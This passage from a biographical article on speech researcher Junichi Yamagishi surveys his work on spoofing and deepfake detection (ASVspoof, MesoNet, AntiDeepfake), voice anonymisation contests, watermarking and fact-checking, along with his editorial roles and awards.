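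Telephone lines made detection only moderately worse. The median EER of the ten best entries ranged from 1.87% to 5.59%, depending on the connection. Speech from the unfamiliar conversion methods was much harder to detect, especially from the newer ones from 2020. Yamagishi concludes in the 2025 lecture that the detectors had probably become too specialised in the methods of the 2019 database.

Different organisers ran into a similar problem with Mandarin. In ADD 2022, a contest that followed on from ASVspoof 2021, they mixed high-quality fakes with background noise and music. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that the best EERs were above 20% for these recordings but below 5% for partly faked ones.

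### Learning from natural speech

To find out what makes a good detector, Wang and Yamagishi (2022) took one design and changed one part at a time. They then combined the resulting detectors. The 2025 lecture gives the EERs:

| Part changed | Single detectors | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Network structure | 2.91–3.24% | 2.72% |
| Training criterion | 2.62–3.41% | 3.17% |
| Spectral features | 3.20–8.52% | 1.10% |
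| Spectral features, plus a network that learns its own | 3.20–8.52% | 0.87% |

The features, meaning the measurements the detector receives, mattered most. Different features reveal different flaws, so detectors using different features made different mistakes and worked well together. Changing the network structure or the training criterion helped little.

It was still unclear which features would expose fake speech made by methods that did not yet exist. In a second study that year, Wang and Yamagishi replaced the hand-designed spectral features with the internal output of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Other researchers had trained these large neural networks on recordings of natural speech, which are plentiful, unlike examples of future fakes.

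The gain was large. With spectral features, the EER rose from about 3% on clean 2019 recordings to 31% on the worst of three compressed test sets, two of which came from the Voice Conversion Challenge. With the pre-trained networks, the worst result was 11.5%. Yamagishi says he does not know why, but he suspects that training on so much natural speech gives a network a clearer boundary around it, so fakes are easier to detect even when the method that made them is new. Hemlata Tak of EURECOM, working with Wang, Yamagishi, Evans and others, improved the results further by distorting the training recordings in various ways.

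### ASVspoof 5

The fifth round was a harder test of these ideas. Earlier rounds relied mostly on the studio-quality recordings in VCTK. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) switched to public-domain audiobooks that thousands of people recorded on all sorts of equipment. Detectors were tested on 737 speakers, with 138,688 real recordings and 542,086 fakes.

The organisers also let the attackers practise against stand-in detectors. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train these detectors. A second group then cloned other speakers, checked the clones against the stand-ins and a verification system, and tuned their methods to get past both. They then used the tuned methods to clone the speakers in the test. In previous rounds the organisers had checked only that the fakes fooled a verification system. In this round they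 also put some fakes through one or both of two adversarial filters: Malafide, which alters a recording to mislead the detector, and Malacopula, which alters it to mislead the verification system.

The baseline detectors, both among the best designs of previous years, had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%. Entrants did much better, particularly under the "open" rules, which allowed outside data and pre-trained networks. The lowest EER was 2.59% under the open rules and 8.61% under the "closed" rules, which allowed only the contest's own training data. Comparing the results of teams that entered both contests is fairer. The open winner's EER was 14.33% in the closed contest, and another team had 26.17% in the closed contest and 3.42% in the open one. Nearly all the leading open entries used pre-trained networks, though the extra data may account for part of the gain.

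Wang and colleagues also found a problem that does not show up in the EER. The ranking uses the best threshold for each detector, chosen using the correct labels, while a bank has to choose one in advance. For the assumed costs and priors, the theoretical threshold is about −0.64 if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. Several leading teams had scaled their scores to between 0 and 1. All of those scores were above the threshold, so a bank that installed the winning open detector unchanged would have accepted every fake. Rescaling the scores can correct this without changing the ranking. One closed entry, which placed third, performed almost as well at the theoretical threshold as at its best one.

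Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in their fuller analysis, *ASVspoof 5*, that many detectors did well overall but did worse under adversarial attacks and after neural compression, which uses a neural network to encode and rebuild the sound. Neural compression is a problem for detectors because it produces a machine-made waveform even when the speaker is real.

### Larger models and newer tests

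Yamagishi's laboratory has continued with pre-training on a larger scale. For its AntiDeepfake models, released in 2025, the team took speech networks with 95 million to 2.2 billion parameters and trained them further to separate real speech from fake. The training data included more than 56,000 hours of natural speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic speech, in over 100 languages. The team then tested the models on several other datasets without adjusting them, and Yamagishi says in the 2025 lecture that the large ones reliably detected various unfamiliar methods.

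Yamagishi does not think size is enough. He says that even the owners of a robust detector will eventually have to rebuild the dataset and retrain it. He and Wang have tried using the detector's confidence to choose which new recordings to add. This worked better than choosing at random, though detection in an unfamiliar language still had room to improve.

Detectors have improved quickly on the ASVspoof 5 test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an EER of 0.14% for a company's detector on all 680,774 recordings, less than an eighteenth of the best figure from 2024. The 2024 teams had to follow the contest's rules on training data, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but the test is clearly easier for detectors than it was.

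Moving from one kind of recording to another remains difficult. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system trained on SpoofCeleb, a database of speech from real-world conditions. On new recordings from SpoofCeleb, its detector had an EER of 0.16%, and the complete system, including verification, had a cost of 0.0375 on a measure similar to the tandem cost. On ASVspoof 5, the complete system's cost was 0.40, more than ten times as high. So training on real-world audio does not by itself solve the problem that De Leon, Yamagishi and the others met when they changed the vocoder in 2012.

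That system was an entry in WildSpoof, a newer contest whose planners include Jee-weon Jung and Hye-jin Shim, two of the organisers of ASVspoof 5. The ASVspoof group does not appear to have announced a sixth round, although its 2026 paper includes a road map for future rounds.

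## National Institute of Informatics: his laboratory, work with Isao Echizen, and honours

Yamagishi joined the National Institute of Informatics (NII) as an associate professor in April 2013, two years before the first ASVspoof contest, while keeping a post in Edinburgh. He also became an associate professor at SOKENDAI, a graduate university whose students do their research at NII and similar institutes, according to NII. He became a professor in 2019. He is also deputy director of NII's Global Research Center for Synthetic Media, which opened in July 2021, according to NII Today's *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023). Isao Echizen, an image-security researcher and Yamagishi's main partner at the institute, directs the center.

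### The laboratory and Xin Wang

In July 2025 the laboratory had eleven members besides Yamagishi: a project associate professor, a project assistant professor, five postdoctoral researchers, three interns from foreign universities and one doctoral student. Alongside its security work, the group does what Yamagishi calls hobby research, such as synthesising rakugo (Japanese comic storytelling) and turning digital scores into piano and guitar sounds. SOKENDAI's *YAMAGISHI Junichi* lists a government grant for 2021–2022 to study whether an AI rakugo performer can entertain people.

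Xin Wang, who appears throughout the later ASVspoof work, arrived as a doctoral student in 2015. According to Wang's CV, he had just finished a master's degree in Hefei under Zhen-Hua Ling, an earlier co-author of Yamagishi's. Yamagishi supervised his doctorate on modelling pitch with neural networks, which he completed in 2018. Wang was a project assistant professor by 2019 and is now a project associate professor. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) pays his salary, and he is leading his own project on combining voice privacy with spoofing detection from 2023 to 2027.

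Wang developed the neural source-filter model, a fast way to generate sound waves, with Shinji Takaki and Yamagishi. Like the HMM voices, the model passes a signal through a filter, but its filter is made of several neural networks that turn a crude signal into natural-sounding speech in stages.

Wang's model was faster than Google DeepMind's WaveNet. A second of speech in Wang's system has 16,000 sample points. WaveNet calculated its points one after another, but Wang's model can calculate them in parallel, so 100 processors would need to do only 160 each. Yamagishi said in 2019 that it could produce two million points in the time the DeepMind method took for 100. He seems to have meant the original WaveNet of 2016, since a much faster version came out in 2017. He credited Wang with the design. Yamagishi had suggested removing one part of a complicated early version, but Wang made a different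 choice, which turned out to be right.

### Isao Echizen

Echizen first worked on protecting films from being recorded in cinemas, and later on protecting people. He designed glasses that stop automatic face recognition, and in 2018 he extracted fingerprints from photographs, taken from three metres away, of people making a peace sign.

Echizen and Yamagishi explained why they worked together in a joint interview, NII Today's *フェイクに挑む* (2019) ("Taking on fakes"). Echizen said that fakes had begun to combine images, sound and text, making them harder to deal with. Yamagishi said that machine learning had made the methods for all these media increasingly similar. Their staff also worked across media. Fuming Fang, for example, belonged to Echizen's laboratory but worked on voice privacy and on a system that changes a person's face and voice in a video at the same time.

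Echizen argued that researchers should work out attacks before criminals do and publish them together with a defence. Despite the danger, Yamagishi wanted to keep improving speech synthesis, which could also give patients their voices back, and to prepare defences as well. This approach depends on having defences ready in time, and the ASVspoof results on unfamiliar fakes show that they sometimes are not.

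By then the two had been collaborating formally for three years. *Pioneering research and social implementation to prevent the spread of fake media*, an award citation from the Japanese engineering society IEICE, traces their work to a 2016 project on "media clones", their term for convincing AI-made copies of real media. Noboru Babaguchi of Osaka University led the project, with Echizen as co-investigator and Yamagishi as a collaborating researcher.

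### MesoNet

Deepfake, software that replaces one person's face in a video with another's, appeared online in autumn 2017. In *MesoNet* (2018), Afchar, Nozick, Yamagishi and Echizen described how the software works and proposed a detector.

The software trains one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses a small picture of a face from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. Each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. To make a fake, the software encodes a picture of person A and rebuilds it with person B's decoder. The result has A's expression and lighting but B's features. Because the compression discards fine detail, the new face is often slightly blurred.

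Tools for detecting altered photographs often examine image noise, but video compression destroys much of it. People looking at a whole face also struggle to spot a fake. Afchar and colleagues therefore looked for clues at a scale between image noise and the whole face, which they called "mesoscopic". Their network, Meso-4, has four layers of filters followed by a small classifier, with only 27,977 adjustable numbers. The smallest of the laboratory's 2025 AntiDeepfake speech models has over 3,000 times as many. A variant of Meso-4, MesoInception-4, examines the image at several scales at once.

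To see what Meso-4 had learned, the researchers generated images that produced the strongest response in particular parts of the network. Parts that pushed the output towards "real" responded to sharply detailed eyes, noses and mouths, while those that pushed it towards "fake" responded to smooth faces against detailed backgrounds, so the network apparently detected fakes by their blurred faces.

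No collection of Deepfake videos existed, so the team downloaded 175 from the internet and added real faces from other online sources. The test set had 2,889 fake and 4,259 real face images. They also tested the networks on Face2Face, an older method that transfers one person's expressions to another's face. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Test | Meso-4 | MesoInception-4 |
|---|---|---|
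| Deepfake, single frames | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| Deepfake, whole videos | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, lossless compression | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| Face2Face, single frames, light compression | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, strong compression | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Face2Face, whole videos, light compression | 95.3% | 95.3% |

To classify whole videos, the researchers averaged the network's outputs over many frames, so a few blurred or badly cropped frames had less effect on the result. Under strong compression, the network misclassified nearly one frame in five. The researchers had to train the networks separately for each kind of fake because one network could not detect both well. The high scores are therefore for methods the detector was trained on.

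IEICE calls MesoNet the world's first method for detecting fake face videos with AI. Afchar and colleagues said only that they knew of no other method aimed specifically at Deepfake. The researchers who compiled the Face2Face videos had already tested a neural network on them and reported better results than MesoNet's, though Afchar and colleagues could not fully reproduce those results.

Researchers still use MesoNet for comparison, and it is one of 13 detectors in *A Large-scale Universal Evaluation Benchmark For Face Forgery Detection* (2024). Its 2018 scores are a poor guide to its performance on current fakes, because it relies on blur, and there is little blur to detect when a newer generator produces sharp faces. Echizen's project has moved to much more general networks. JST's report on the project for 2024 describes good results from vision transformers that learned from images without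 labels. Yamagishi's group had similarly turned to networks trained on natural speech.

### From face detectors to Synthetiq Vision

In 2019 H. H. Nguyen, Fang, Yamagishi and Echizen published a detector that also marks the altered part of a face. Another detector from that year was meant to work better on unfamiliar fakes. Echizen said in the 2019 interview that the group had reduced errors to between 0.67% and 0.77% on uncompressed video, where detection is easier than on most video online. The researchers later released OpenForensics, a dataset of images with several faces in each, and developed a "cyber vaccine", which hides information in a picture so that a program can recover the original face if someone later replaces it.

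The synthetic media centre turned the detection research into a program, Synthetiq Vision, in 2021. A customer uploads a video, and the program returns a score and a copy of the video showing which areas, such as the eyes, mouth or chin, influenced the decision. Yamagishi warned in the 2023 interview that the marked areas do not necessarily help a person see what is wrong.

Echizen said the team built everything a business would need, including user registration and video handling, because nobody would have used the core detector alone. NII licenses the program to several Japanese companies for a fee. CyberAgent, a digital advertising company, adopted it in 2023, which IEICE describes as the first practical use of fake-face detection in Japan. Most enquiries, however, came from companies that wanted to catch fraudulent applications in online identity checks rather than celebrity deepfakes.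 Neither Echizen nor Yamagishi gave an error rate for the program in the interview.

### VoicePersonae

Yamagishi led VoicePersonae, a French-Japanese project funded by JST from 2018 to 2023, in which Echizen also took part. It supported research on both better voice cloning and protection against it. In *VoicePersonae*, the project's annual report for 2022, Yamagishi explained that the researchers deliberately developed opposing technologies together, pairing voice conversion with fake detection and anonymisation with re-identification. Progress on one side was supposed to advance the other.

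The combination also had a practical reason. Yamagishi had pointed out in 2019 that anonymising a voice and producing fakes for a detection contest both require high-quality synthesis. A better generator such as Wang's could therefore help defenders as well as attackers.

JST then funded a follow-up, Personalia, which began in 2024. According to Yamagishi Lab's *About the project*, commercial cloning services and reports of their abuse had made it urgent to move countermeasures from the laboratory into real-world use.

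### Speaker anonymisation

Speaker anonymisation alters a recording before its owner publishes it, whereas detection helps only after someone has made a fake. It keeps the words but changes the voice to stop people recognising the speaker or cloning the voice. Fang, Wang, Yamagishi, Echizen and French colleagues proposed an anonymisation method in 2019, and a version of it became a standard baseline.

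The program first separates the recording into three parts. A speech recogniser describes the sounds being spoken, and another program measures the pitch. A third, trained to tell people apart, summarises the voice in a list of 512 numbers called an x-vector.

The program changes only the x-vector. It compares the original with those of a pool of other speakers, finds the 200 that differ most, picks 100 of these at random and uses their average as the new x-vector. (In the 2019 interview Fang had described averaging with similar voices instead.) Wang's neural source-filter model then generates speech from the new x-vector and the original sounds and pitch. The result should sound like a person who does not exist, and the original x-vector cannot be recovered from the average.

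The other two parts also carry traces of the speaker, which weakens the method. People have characteristic intonation, and a recogniser's description of a sound can still reflect who made it. Later systems try to remove these traces. One multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Another replaces each detailed description of a sound with the nearest entry from a limited list, so fewer personal differences remain.

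### What the VoicePrivacy contests found

Yamagishi and his French partners, including researchers at the national computer science institute Inria, set up the VoicePrivacy contests in 2020 to compare such systems. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems to the latest round, held in 2024, as Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*.

The organisers judge privacy by attacking each system. Their attacker has other recordings of the same people and a copy of the anonymisation program. The attacker runs those recordings through the program, retrains a speaker verification system on anonymised speech and tries to match voices. A high EER is good here because it means the attacker makes many mistakes, and an EER of 50% would be no better than guessing.

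The 2024 contest had four privacy categories, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has recordings of 1,000 people, one of whom is the anonymised speaker. At an EER of 10%, the attacker can narrow the list to about 100 people, with a 90% chance that the speaker is among them. At 40%, about 400 people remain, with a 60% chance that the speaker is among them. A system can therefore qualify for the lowest category and still leave most speakers fairly easy to trace.

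Yamagishi says that every system in the 2020 and 2022 rounds gave some privacy protection, but that demanding more protection made the speech less useful. He recommends different methods for secure and casual uses.

In 2024 the teams had to preserve emotion as well as words, which made it harder to hide the speaker's identity. The most thorough way to remove a voice is to transcribe the speech and have a synthesiser read the text, but this also removes much of the emotion. Voice conversion keeps more emotion but hides the speaker less well. A team from Johns Hopkins University chose between the two methods at random for each recording, and could adjust the balance between privacy and emotion by changing the odds.

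One team entered systems in the 30% and 40% categories without anonymising the attacker's training data in the required way. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attack and made the team's privacy scores too high. A high EER shows resistance only to the attacker that the organisers tried, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks raise doubts about the results. Changing the voice also does not protect speakers who say their own name. The contest measured privacy on audiobook readings and emotion on recordings of ten actors, so it did not test directly whether emotional speech stays anonymous.

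Anonymised speech is nonetheless good enough for some uses. The Japanese broadcaster NHK adopted the group's voice privacy method in 2024. The laboratory has also anonymised VoxCeleb2, a large collection of speech from the web, so that others could train speaker recognition without using real voices. A system trained on the result had an EER of 7.3%, against 1.3% with the original recordings. (For that system a low figure is better.)

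### Retraining, watermarks and fact-checking

Detectors need regular retraining because, as Yamagishi said in the 2025 lecture, nobody can collect every method of generating fake speech in advance. The hard part is training them to recognise new methods without losing their ability to recognise old ones.

Watermarking avoids some of this difficulty. A company that sells synthetic speech hides an inaudible signal in its output, and a matching decoder finds it later. Lauri Juvela and Wang trained a generator to add the signal while producing the speech, which avoids the delay of a separate step. In a 2025 paper, Wanying Ge, Wang and Yamagishi hid a description of the speaker's voice in a recording. If someone later converts the voice, it no longer matches the hidden description.

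Yamagishi does not regard watermarks as a general solution. He says they are currently about as accurate as detectors, and that only a company's own decoder can read its watermark. He sees them as a way for a company to prove that someone has misused its product. They do not help identify output from generators whose makers add no watermark.

He also works on automatic fact-checking, in which a program compares a written claim with a database of knowledge. Here too, training on a new database can erase what a program learned from earlier ones, and in 2022 Canasai Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed a training method to preserve it. Since October 2024 Yamagishi has worked on fact-checking in a national programme against disinformation, and in 2026 he co-wrote a paper on a dataset for checking scientific claims.

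### Editorial work and honours

Yamagishi Lab's *Junichi Yamagishi* lists him as an associate editor of *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*, a leading journal in the field, from 2014 to 2017 and a senior associate editor from 2019 to 2023. He sat on the IEEE's speech and language committee from 2013 to 2019 and chaired SynSIG, the speech synthesis group of the International Speech Communication Association, from 2017 to 2021. He served on an Asia-Pacific committee on multimedia security from 2018 to 2023 and joined the education board of the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2021.

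Four of his honours have a citation or a named paper:

| Year | Honour | Work recognised | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Young Scientists' Prize, Japanese education ministry | Speaker adaptation in speech synthesis and its use in welfare | – |
| 2023 | IEEE BTAS/IJCB 5-Year Highest Impact Award | The 2019 paper on detecting fake faces and marking the altered areas | Nguyen, Fang and Echizen, as co-authors |
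| 2024 | IEICE Achievement Award | Research against fake media and its practical use | Echizen and Babaguchi |
| 2025 | Award for Science and Technology, Japanese education ministry | "Pioneering Research to Prevent the Spread and Generation of Fake Media" | Echizen and Babaguchi |

His laboratory also lists the Acoustical Society of Japan's Itakura Prize (2010), the Information Processing Society of Japan's Kiyasu award (2013), the JSPS Prize (2016) and the Docomo Mobile Science Award (2018), without saying what they were for. It lists a best paper award from the 2017 WIFS, an IEEE workshop on information forensics, but does not name the paper. He also co-authored a paper, with Ling as first author, that won an IEEE Young Author Best Paper Award for 2010.

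In its announcement of the 2025 award, the National Institute of Informatics (2025) gives Echizen and his colleagues most of the credit for recognising the threat early and for the face detectors. It credits the project centred on Yamagishi with a method for protecting voice privacy and with the large collection of real and fake speech for ASVspoof.
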